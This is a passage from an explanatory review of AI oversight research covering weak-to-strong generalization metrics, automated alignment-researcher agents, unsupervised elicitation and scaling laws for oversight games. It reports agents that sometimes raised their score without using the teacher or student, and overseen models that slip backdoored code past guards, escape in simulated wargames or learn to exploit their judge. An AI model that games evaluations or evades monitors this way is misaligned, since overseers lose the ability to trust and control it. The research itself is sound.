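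Measuring capability on other benchmarks with different questions removes these shared errors, but not the effect of real differences in the ceiling. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, and weak training brings three students of increasing capability to 70%. If their ceilings are 75%, 80% and 90%, their PGRs are 0.67, 0.50 and 0.33. PGR then has a perfect negative rank correlation with capability, even though all three students reached the same score. The image classifiers show a milder version of this pattern.

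A better teacher also lowers PGR unless the student improves enough to offset it. In the example with a PGR of 0.70, if the teacher's score rises by ten points, the student's must rise by three for PGR to stay the same. Burns and colleagues found that PGR rose with teacher size on language and chess tasks, so their students must have improved by more than the amount needed to keep PGR constant, and the arithmetic can't explain that result.

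### What pretraining contributes

Model size and the amount of pretraining usually increase together, so it is hard to tell which one lets a student outperform its teacher. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, separated the two by using copies of the same model saved at different points in its pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained each copy to predict which of two replies is more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a model with about a billion parameters.

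The earliest pretraining checkpoints, such as the first 15 of Pythia-6.9B, did not beat the teacher. Later checkpoints did, and their performance then levelled off. The student's size was constant within each series, so the difference came from what the student had learned in pretraining.

Yao and colleagues also offer a theory of why this happens. They represent the correct rule for a task as a direction in a space with very many dimensions, and training as a gradual turn towards it. A random starting direction is almost at right angles to the correct one, and for hard tasks the noise in training then drowns out the signal, even if all the labels are correct. Pretraining can start the student inside a region around the correct direction. There, the weak labels pull it mostly the right way, despite the teacher's bias. After *T* training steps, the expected squared distance from the correct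 direction is at most about

*k* *D*₀ + (1 − *k*) *D*∞

where *k* starts at 1 and shrinks with each step. *D*₀ is the squared distance at the edge of the region, and *D*∞ is a smaller limit that grows with the teacher's bias. Pretraining therefore determines whether the student gets into the region at all, and the teacher's bias limits how close to the correct rule it is sure to get. This fits the pattern in the saved copies, with early failure, then improvement and a plateau.

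The theory is highly simplified and uses a standard statistical procedure (principal component analysis) to represent pretraining. The paper also reports that a simple classifier's accuracy on the student's internal representations before weak training closely predicted how well the student did afterwards (*R*² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness). This result is less striking because the students were themselves simple classifiers on top of a frozen model.

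Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach a compatible result for small neural networks. The student learns the easy, task-specific part of a problem from the teacher and keeps from pretraining a harder part that the teacher could not learn. But they also prove that a student can beat its teacher with no extra knowledge. In a simple regression model, this happens when the teacher has overfitted the noise in its data and the student smooths some of it out. Prior knowledge is therefore the most likely source of a positive PGR for large language models, but not the only possible one.

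This matters for the most impressive result in Burns and colleagues' paper, the jump in median PGR to nearly 80% with the added confidence term. The term changes the label that the student learns from to

(1 − *α*) × teacher's label + *α* × student's own answer

For the largest students, *α* rises to 0.75 early in training, so three quarters of the label comes from the student. The method also sets the cutoff for the student's answers so that half of each batch counts as positive, which uses the fact that the researchers had balanced the datasets.

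The gain could mean that the student made better use of the weak labels, or that it was freer to ignore them. The student's score from prompting alone, before any training, would help distinguish these explanations. If prompting already gave a PGR of 0.75, the weak labels would have contributed very little, whereas if it gave 0.20, they would have contributed most of the recovered performance.

Relying on the student's own answers can also lower PGR. With GPT-2 as teacher and Qwen-14B as student, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* found that the confidence term raised PGR from 46% to 61% on SciQ but lowered it from 4% to −11% on BoolQ.

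Burns and colleagues caution that their models had probably read text much like the test questions during pretraining. This caveat applies less to the image experiment, whose students had never seen a label in pretraining. Its PGRs of 58% and 42% suggest that weak labels can also elicit knowledge that a model has only picked up indirectly, at least when the task is to name what is in a picture.

### Copying the teacher's mistakes

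The paper's other main caveat is that a student may imitate its teacher's errors. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of zero, however capable it was. In these experiments, larger students repeated the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, which raised their PGR. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, and therefore better at copying human errors. If so, PGR could fall as models become more capable, even on tasks where it has risen so far.

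How much a student copies its teacher's mistakes depends on the kind of mistakes as well as their number. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate but different error patterns, and PGR varied widely between them. In a simplified experiment on SciQ, students that could easily reproduce the teacher's errors barely outperformed the teacher, but when the same number of errors were random, students were much more accurate than their labels. A study that replaces a small model's labels with randomly corrupted ones could therefore report a much higher PGR even if the student and the teacher's accuracy stayed the same.

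Mistakes also become more systematic when the teacher labels unfamiliar data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), a teacher trained on clean photographs labeled corrupted ones, such as blurred or noisy images. PGR was positive on clean photographs but negative for 11 of 19 types of corruption, where the student did worse than its teacher.

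PGR also depends on how long the student trains. On language tasks, stopping when the student scored best against the correct answers gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, because a real supervisor would not have the correct answers, but it shows how much a student can lose by learning its teacher's errors. They also note that with unlimited weak labels, plain training should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which the student eventually lost its advantage as the number of teacher-labelled examples grew, even when it was far larger than its teacher.

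## What do the highest recovery scores show about supervision?

In April 2026, nine AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97 when training a strong student on a weak teacher's labels, after two human researchers had reached 0.23 on the same problem (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). A PGR this high can come from good supervision or from a student that needed very little of it. Pseudocode for several of the agents' methods is public, so readers can check what the teacher contributed at each step.

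### How the agents reached 0.97

The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer one with four billion. The researchers chose this pair because the gap between the two is large, the teacher still beats guessing, and a training run takes less than two hours. There were three tasks, each with some test questions of a different kind from the training data:

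| Task | Question for the model | Training data | Test data of a different kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | Which of two replies is better? | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | Is this solution correct? | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025 |
| Code | Is this program correct? | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

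Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task. One trained the student on all the weak labels, another only on the labels the teacher was confident about, and a third on labels derived from the student's own predictions. The fourth trained the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge. A fifth baseline prompted the untrained student. Most of the baselines had a PGR of around 0.2, and the best tuned method reached 0.23 on chat.

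The agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the chat task for five days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their results and code. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) have since tried such agents on ten alignment failures in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

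The comparison with the human researchers somewhat favors the agents. The agents worked for 800 hours, about seven times what two people work in seven eight-hour days. They could also have their predictions scored as often as they liked, so the test set helped guide the search, and selection probably raised the top score somewhat. In some runs the agents raised the score without using the teacher or the student, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it detected. Still, selection is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 0.23 and 0.97, and the best method also did well on tasks the agents had not used to develop it.

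### A method that corrects the teacher's labels

Wen, Qiu and colleagues give pseudocode for five methods with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, though not for the one that reached 0.97. One of the five, EM Posterior, had a PGR of 0.78. It treats each weak label as an unreliable report of the correct answer and estimates how unreliable that report is likely to be. ("EM" stands for expectation–maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating hidden labels and refitting the model that uses them.)

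| Step in EM Posterior | Source of the signal |
|---|---|
| 1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, with several prompts and both orders, and record how strongly it prefers one | Student |
| 2. Describe each example by the teacher's confidence, the student's average preference, the stability of that preference across prompts, and whether the two models agree | Both |
| 3. Estimate from these features how often the teacher errs on each kind of example | Both |
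| 4. Combine the teacher's label with the student's preference to get a new label | Both, or the student alone where the teacher seems no better than chance |
| 5. Train the student on the new labels, use its predictions to re-estimate the teacher's errors, and recompute the labels. Do this twice | Mostly the student, which has by now trained on the combined labels |

Step 4 is an application of Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives reply A a probability *p* of being better, the teacher says B is better, and the teacher is right on a share *t* of such examples. The new probability that A is better is

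*p*(1 − *t*) / (*p*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *p*)*t*)

(The actual method lets the teacher's error rate differ depending on which reply is better.)

If the student gives A 80% and the teacher is right 60% of the time, the result is 73%, so the new label still favours A. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the result is 31% and the label changes to B. In general, the teacher's label prevails only if the teacher's reliability, *t*, is greater than the student's confidence, *p*. At *t* = 50%, the teacher has no influence.

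The method also has to estimate *t* from only the teacher's labels and the student's predictions, because the researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' workspace. A teacher that is right where the student is consistently wrong may therefore look unreliable, and the method would then discard the labels that would help the student most.

### A method that needs the teacher mainly for direction

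The method with a PGR of 0.93 relies on the teacher even less. It starts with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which searches a model's internal activations for a direction along which contradictory statements, such as "A is better" and "B is better", get confident and opposite scores. A simple classifier called a probe then measures where each example falls along that direction.

| Step in the consistency-probe method | Source of the signal |
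|---|---|
| 1. Train a probe on each layer of the student and keep the one that best meets the CCS criterion | Student |
| 2. Decide which end of the probe's direction means "A is better" by checking which choice agrees with most of the weak labels | Teacher |
| 3. Give each example a high weight where the probe and the teacher agree and a very low one where they disagree | Both |
| 4. Train the student for one pass on examples drawn according to these weights | Teacher's labels, after the student's probe has filtered them |
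| 5. Make small random changes to the student and move towards those that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the two replies swap places | Student |
| 6. Repeat the whole process 16 times and combine the predictions | No new signal |

Step 2 settles a single binary choice, which even a poor teacher can make reliably. Suppose the probe separates good replies from bad ones with 80% accuracy, the teacher is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the probe's direction is correct, the two would agree on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of examples. A majority over 400 examples would then pick the right direction about 99% of the time.

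Step 5 uses no labels. Let *p* be the probability that the student gives to A being better when A comes first, and *p*′ the probability that it gives to B being better when B comes first. The score to be maximised is the average of

(1 − |*p* − (1 − *p*′)|) × |2*p* − 1|

With *p* = 0.9 and *p*′ = 0.2, this is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With *p* = 0.1 and *p*′ = 0.8, it is also 0.72, although the student prefers the other reply. The step therefore rewards a student that is consistently wrong as much as one that is consistently right. Only steps 2 and 4 push the student towards the right answers, so the teacher can matter a great deal while supplying very little information.

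The student trains on the teacher's labels in step 4, but step 3 has already removed most of the labels that the probe disagrees with, so the remaining ones are mainly those that the student's internal states already support. One way to test how much these labels add, which the post doesn't report trying, would be to use them only for the choice in step 2, shuffle them before step 4 and measure how far PGR falls.

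At least one method that the agents found depends less visibly on the student. They trained the student on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, and then on the full set with a lower learning rate. Every label and every choice of example came from the teacher. The method's PGR was 0.68, about three times the best human result, so weak labels alone can recover much of the performance gap if the training uses them well. They may do this by bringing out what the student already knows, and settling that would require a comparison with a student that had no teacher.

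### Transfer to other tasks and a larger model

The researchers applied two methods from the chat task to mathematics and code. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate but could not add or remove steps. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline on code. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the student's unaided predictions, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics.

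This failure is probably the clearest evidence that the second method got its signal mostly from the student's own predictions. On the code task, the teacher still provided labels that were better than chance. If the method had relied mostly on those labels, the student's weaker predictions should have mattered less.

The researchers also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system and data showing which chat replies people find helpful. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The technical post identifies the method in this trial as EM Posterior, whose PGR of 0.78 on the chat task was well below the highest. Anthropic nevertheless describes the method as the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reports that the winning method failed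 to transfer.

The trial failed at step 1. When the researchers asked the base model to choose between two replies by producing a single letter, its preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. For example, if the student gives reply A a probability of only 55% and a teacher that is right 70% of the time prefers B, the formula lowers A's probability to 34%, so the teacher's label stands. When the student's preferences are this weak, EM Posterior does little more than train on the weak labels.

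Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, and that letting it reason before answering might have worked better. This is plausible, since an experiment with a different method had already elicited useful preferences from the same base model. But a more capable student did not by itself produce a bigger gain here, so a high PGR on a small model is weak evidence about a larger one until someone has found a way to elicit the larger model's knowledge.

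### What a student can recover without a teacher

That earlier experiment comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), trains a model on labels that it generates for itself. ICM looks for a set of labels *D* with a high value of

*U*(*D*) = *α* *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

*P*(*D*) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, so it is high when the labels appear to follow a single concept. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled correct, and *α* sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if *U* rises,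 and sometimes if *U* falls, though the latter happens less often as the search goes on.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models trained on labels from different sources. GPT-4o, the outside labeller, had the advantage of heavy training on human feedback.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels (ICM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1% (correct labels) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
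| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% (correct labels) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (one human label each) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% (correct labels) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

If the first row were reported as a weak-to-strong result with a teacher that scored 65%, the student's PGR would be (77.0 − 65) / (78.1 − 65) = 0.92, even though the teacher supplied no labels. If a student trained on a real teacher's labels had the same PGR, it would be hard to credit the teacher without knowing what ICM or a similar method achieves on the same data.

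The kind of errors in these labels matters too. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the models did substantially worse. Burns and colleagues had found that random errors do less harm than a weak teacher's errors. Together, these results suggest that a student learns best from labels that match its own understanding. Both of the agents' methods above select for such labels.

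ICM may not be necessary. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, put a few examples with random labels in the prompt and recovered 53–93% of the gap between a plain prompt and one full of correctly labelled examples. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, but the examples show the model the type of question and the answer format. A simple method that feeds the model's predictions back to it as examples, after removing contradictions, recovered 83–100%. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that closing most of the gap is "not a very high bar". Even the untrained student's score from a plain prompt is therefore too low a floor for judging supervision on these tasks.

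They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With settings that the original researchers had confirmed, its label accuracy on the helpfulness task rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%. The TruthfulQA result is probably inflated, because the rule for removing contradictions grouped answers by their correct labels, which leaked some information about those labels. The general finding doesn't depend on either result, because the simpler methods came close to correct labels on the other tasks too.

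Increasing the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 raised scores from training on correct labels by roughly ten points. The unsupervised methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Shrivastava and colleagues think that the models learned something new in the larger runs. If so, a strong ceiling from a small training set mostly measures what is easy to elicit, and a PGR close to 1 against that ceiling does not measure how much more a supervisor could teach.

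Burns and colleagues had seen a milder form of the same effect. When they began by training the student to predict the text of chatbot conversations, with no preference labels, PGR on the chatbot-reply task rose by 10 to 20 percentage points, even though they gave the strong ceiling the same extra training. This step only made the student more familiar with the material and did not change the supervision.

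### Does elicitation count as oversight?

A commenter on *OpenAI superalignment weak to strong generalization*, a forum post about Burns and colleagues' paper, objected that if a prompt with five examples already gives most of the PGR, the weak supervisor is "just eliciting the knowledge that's already there".

Burns and colleagues would largely accept this description, but they would object to the word "just". They argue that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked, so a supervisor only needs to elicit that knowledge. They most want to elicit judgements about whether an action is safe, a statement is true or a program is secure. A model that can recognise a dangerous program but approves it anyway is a serious alignment problem, and eliciting its knowledge would fix that problem. Cotra's original proposal for sandwiching experiments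 also aimed to elicit what a model already knows.

Weak labels also appear to do more to the student than pick a direction. Before the student trained on weak labels, a probe trained on correct labels read the right answer from its internal states 72% of the time. Afterward, the same kind of probe was right 78% of the time, compared with 82% for a student fully trained on correct labels. Training on weak labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a similar theoretical account. It assumes that the student has relevant knowledge from pretraining and studies how weak labels make that knowledge salient.

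The opposing charge is that this work is capability research under another name. Ren and colleagues make that charge against scalable oversight in general, and the choice of tasks here gives it some support. Scores on TruthfulQA and school mathematics both correlate closely with general capability, and Wen, Ankner and colleagues themselves call their three main benchmarks popular measures of capability. On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than correct labels with an 8-billion-parameter model and about as well with a 70-billion-parameter one. Any developer would want a method that gets higher scores from a base model, whatever their views on safety.

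A method that made models reliably honest would also be commercially useful, so commercial usefulness isn't a good reason to dismiss the work. It matters more whether the supervisor or the student determines the concept elicited from the model. On the usual test sets, the right answer is also the pattern the student finds most obvious, so a method that follows that pattern looks as good as one that follows the supervisor.

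Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a task that the model could not solve using only what it already knew. They supposed that someone prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. On this task, even a careless teacher who knew the preference would give the student information it lacked, so a high PGR would be evidence of supervision.

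The preference for the sun is artificial, but Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues found the same weakness in more realistic settings in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They gave models political statements and asked whether each was factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. In mathematics problems, adding a character who agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points.

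A little supervision sometimes helped, even when it came from an unrelated task. Canavan and colleagues also tested whether methods could separate malicious computer commands from safe ones when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no method that learned from those examples scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on correctly labelled comparisons of which number is larger scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Anyone could have supplied these labels, but how much they helped depended on the model. The study did not include weak-to-strong methods, so whether a teacher's labels would have prevented these failures is unknown.

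Elicitation is therefore a reasonable goal for alignment, but a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences is weak evidence of oversight. It shows that a method can get a student to use nearly everything it would have learned from correct labels on that task. The student presumably already shared the raters' idea of a better reply, so the teacher had to do little more than indicate which labels meant "better". Wen, Ankner and colleagues accept a similar limit in their own proposal. People would write the principles and ICM would label which replies follow them, but people would still check, perhaps with scalable oversight, that the model had understood the principles as intended.

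## How fast does skill at oversight grow with general capability?

Judge accuracy and PGR each describe one combination of models at a time. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tests many combinations in the four oversight games that IAIFI summarised, and measures how skill at overseeing and skill at defeating oversight change with general capability.

### Two ratings for every model

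Each game has an overseer, which the paper calls the Guard, and an overseen model, called Houdini, that tries to defeat it. Engels and colleagues paired models in both roles and recorded how often each overseer beat each overseen model. From these win rates they calculated two Elo ratings for every model, *E_G* for its skill as overseer and *E_H* for its skill as the overseen side. By the formula that Khan and colleagues used to rate debaters, the probability that the overseer wins is

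*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E_H* − *E_G*)/400))

If the overseen model is 400 points ahead, the overseer's chance is 9%.

They then plotted both ratings against the model's Elo on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They used Arena Elo as a proxy for general capability. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B at 1103 to a version of GPT-4o at 1377. By the same formula, voters would prefer the top model to the bottom one about 83% of the time.

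Engels and colleagues expect skill at any game to follow a curve with three phases. Below some level of general capability, a model can't really play, so its rating stays at a floor. Above that level, the rating rises with capability, and it stops rising once the model plays as well as the game allows. If *g* is general Elo, the rating in the game is

- *E*₁ when *g* ≤ *g*₁
- *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁) when *g*₁ < *g* < *g*₂
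- *E*₂ when *g* ≥ *g*₂

Here *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the points where the rise begins and ends, *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the ratings on the two flat stretches, and *α* = (*E*₂ − *E*₁)/(*g*₂ − *g*₁) is the slope. A slope of 2 means each extra point of general Elo adds two points of skill at the game.

To check the curve's shape, the researchers had models write programs for a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. All three phases appeared, with some outliers among the weaker models. For the oversight games, the researchers used a statistical criterion to choose simpler curves where the data did not show every phase, and their later predictions use straight lines. Only the counting game therefore provides good support for the full curve. The curve is still a useful warning, because if every model tested fell on the same flat stretch,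 the slope would be zero even in a game where capability matters a great deal.

### Slopes in the four games

Mafia is a party game in which five villagers, the overseers, try to identify one secret opponent through discussion and votes. In the debate game, the overseen model argues both sides of a question and the overseer is the judge, so the overseer's win rate is the judge's accuracy. (IAIFI's summary describes the overseer as the debater on the true side, but in the paper the overseer is the judge.) The other two games are Backdoor Code, a code review, and Wargames, a simulated escape.

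| Game | Overseer's skill as general Elo rises | Overseen model's skill as general Elo rises | Side that gains faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises | Overseer |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | Overseen model |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | Overseer |

The entry for the overseen model in Wargames is a little uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers' summary post, describes that model's skill as rising, but more slowly than the overseer's and with a messier fit.

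Engels and colleagues call the debate result promising because it suggests that a capable judge could stay effective against extremely persuasive debaters. They expected the flat line, which makes sense if greater skill helps the false side of a debate as much as the true one. But Khan and colleagues had found that judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters, which would appear in this game as a falling rating for the overseen model. A flat line means that better debaters neither mislead the judge nor help it, which falls short of what Kenton and colleagues wanted from oversight. Another version of the paper assumes that slightly negative slopes are really flat and sets them to zero in its predictions, which could hide a small benefit from better debaters.

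The steep slope in Backdoor Code partly reflects ordinary programming ability. More capable models more often produced an entry that met the game's rules, but their valid entries were no more likely to get past the overseer. So a rating for skill at defeating oversight can reflect a good deal of general capability, as judge accuracy can.

### What a slope adds to a correlation

A correlation would have missed most of this, because it ignores how fast skill rises and describes only one side of the contest.

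Suppose the overseer starts 100 rating points behind the model it oversees, so that it wins 36% of the time. A new generation of models then adds 200 points of general Elo to both sides. The result depends on the two slopes:

| Overseer's slope | Overseen model's slope | Overseer gains | Overseen model gains | Overseer's new success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 200 | 200 | 36% |
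| 1.0 | 1.5 | 200 | 300 | 24% |

In every row, the overseer's skill is perfectly correlated with general capability and grows at the same rate. Yet the success rate rises in one row, stays the same in another and falls in the third. An overseer with a slope of only 0.2 would improve to a 41% success rate if the overseen model's skill did not grow.

The same reasoning covers overseers that are weaker than the models they oversee. Let the overseer have general Elo *g* and the overseen model *g* + *δ*, and suppose that both ratings follow straight lines with intercepts *a_G* and *a_H* and slopes *m_G* and *m_H*. Then

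log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = [(*a_G* − *a_H*) + (*m_G* − *m_H*)*g* − *m_H* *δ*] / 400

The difference in intercepts is one side's built-in advantage in the game. The difference in slopes determines how the overseer's skill relative to its opponent changes as both sides improve together, and *m_H* *δ* is how much the capability gap lowers that relative skill.

When people are the overseers, *g* stays fixed and only *δ* grows. The trend then depends only on how fast the overseen model's skill rises, not on the overseer's slope, which comes from comparing one model with another. By these results, a human judge's success rate should hold steady in debate and drop quickly in Backdoor Code, assuming that people can be placed on the same scale as models at all.

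### Success rates at a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to predict the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a model that is stronger still. They divide the total gap into *n* equal steps. Every step has to succeed, so the overall success rate is the product of the *n* win rates. When both slopes are 1, this comes to

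*p*(*n*) = (1 + 10^((Δ/*n* − *b*)/400))^(−*n*)

where Δ is the total gap in general Elo and *b* is the overseer's rating advantage over an equally capable opponent.

With a gap of 400 points, if equally capable models are evenly matched (*b* = 0), a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%, because the smaller gaps don't make up for having to win twice. If the game favours the overseer by 400 points, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and three steps 56%. Nesting helps when the overseer already has an advantage, but too many steps lower the success rate again.

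With the best number of steps for each game, the predicted success rates at a 400-point gap were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames.

The 51.7% success rate for debate is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other three games. If the debaters' line really is flat, the gap doesn't lower the judge's success rate, so the starting judge would also have been hardly better than a coin toss.

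Wargames has the lowest rate even though its slopes favour the overseer. The overseer evidently starts too far behind for the better slope to make up the difference at a gap of this size. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend oversight games that give the overseer both a head start and a steeper slope.

The predictions get worse for stronger systems. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* puts the success rate close to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 Arena points, although debate levels off at about 50%, which is chance, in the paper's curves.

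All of these numbers are extrapolations, because the models in the panel span 274 points and no overseer faced an opponent 400 points above it. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest overseen models did not win significantly more than half their games against the weakest overseers, and the prediction of 10% depends on a steep line continuing past the data. The predictions also require that neither side's skill levels off and that failures at different steps are independent.

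Across a 400-point gap, small errors in a slope change the overseer's chances a lot. If the two sides are evenly matched at equal capability and both have a slope of 1, the overseer has a 9% chance of success in a single step. If the overseen model's slope were 0.5 instead, the chance would be 24%. Fourteen models, many of them from the same few developers, don't give a very precise estimate of a slope.

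### How well do the slopes measure oversight?

Arena Elo measures voters' preferences, so a developer can raise it by making a model more agreeable. Engels and colleagues suspect that this explains why some models do worse in the counting game than their Elo predicts. Random error in Elo would shrink both slopes by about the same proportion, so the difference between them would look too small but keep its sign. Error that varied by developer could distort the comparison more.

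The debate result has a more serious weakness because its main dataset is TruthfulQA, on which chat models' scores have a capability correlation of about 81%. The overseer's slope therefore reflects both what the judge already knows and any skill it has at weighing arguments. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, but the slopes were mostly flat for both sides on BoolQ. The QuALITY result is the most reassuring of these because the judge can't see the story in Kenton and colleagues' design, which the debate game follows.

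The before-and-after answers that Carro and colleagues collected separate the two influences. They kept the debater the same, Claude Opus 4.5, and changed only the judge. The questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology. These are the results for judges that had not been given a prior belief about the topic:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Change in points |
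|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +6 |

These models' accuracy already differed by 21 points before the debate, and debate changed it little for most of them, so the overseer's slope would look misleadingly steep if we measured only accuracy after debate. Only Gemma's fall and GPT-5.2's rise were statistically significant. Still, the newest judges gained accuracy and the smallest lost a lot, which suggests that a judge needs a certain level of ability before debate helps it.

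Other work points the opposite way. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a stronger judge from the same model family cut debate's lead over consultancy from 0.140 to 0.033 on programming problems. That paper compares debate with consultancy rather than with the judge's earlier answer, so the results don't flatly contradict each other. Very weak judges may be unable to follow a debate and very strong ones may not need it, so judges in between would benefit most. Kenton and colleagues' text-only results fit this pattern, with a gain for GPT-3.5 but losses for the weakest and strongest judges. If this explanation is right, the protocol gain wouldn't change linearly with the judge's capability.

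Two other studies also conflict with the Mafia slopes, which favour detection. *Among Us* (2025) gave 18 models separate Elo ratings for deceiving and for detecting deception in another social game. Models trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) used a smaller version of Mafia and found no uniform advantage for larger models. The best detector was Grok 3 Mini, a lightweight model that beat Claude Opus 4.1. Both the rules and the models differ between these studies, so it is hard to know which difference explains the conflicting results. A general claim that detection improves faster than deception would need evidence from much more than one game.

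As of December 2026, nobody appears to have refitted the four games with newer models. The closest parallel has no deception in it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and the same 15 check one another's solutions. Overall, a checker's balanced accuracy rose almost in a straight line with its own ability to solve the problems. When they sorted the problems by difficulty, the line broke up:

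- On problems of medium difficulty, checking improved steadily with ability.
- On easy problems, small gains in ability among the best checkers brought large gains in accuracy.
- On hard problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65% in mathematics and hardly rose at all in the other subjects.

A single slope for a whole game averages over differences like these. The flat result on hard problems is the worrying one for oversight, because those are the problems where people will most need a capable overseer.

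Zhou and colleagues also found a large effect on the overseen side. As the checker, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. In the Elo formula, this difference equals a gain of about 400 points for the overseen side. The stronger models contradicted themselves less often, and their early mistakes carried through into solutions that were wrong but consistent. The overseen side's slope can evidently be steep even when no model is trying to deceive.

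Engels and colleagues only prompted their models to act as adversaries, and they acknowledge that this may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests a harder case, in which a model trains on a judge's verdicts and can learn to exploit the judge. The judge, much like a human overseer, stays the same while the model changes. Its verdicts became less closely related to the truth during training. A deliberately weakened judge that read an answer, a critique and a rebuttal deteriorated about as fast as the standard judge did without the rebuttal, but from a lower starting point. The rebuttal almost made up for the weaker judge's lower accuracy, but it did not stop the decline.

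## What would an oversight metric independent of capability look like?

Judge accuracy can rise because agents are right more often, and PGR can rise because students have more prior knowledge. An oversight metric should exclude these effects but still change when oversight gets better or worse. No published metric fully does this, but the requirements for one follow fairly directly from the problems with judge accuracy.

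### What the metric has to do

When the agent picks its own answer, judge accuracy is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*r*, where *q* is the agent's accuracy, *a* is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and *r* is the share of wrong answers it rejects. A new agent can raise *q* without any change in the judge, so the metric should leave *q* out. It should include both *a* and *r*, because a judge can get a perfect score on either one by always giving the same verdict.

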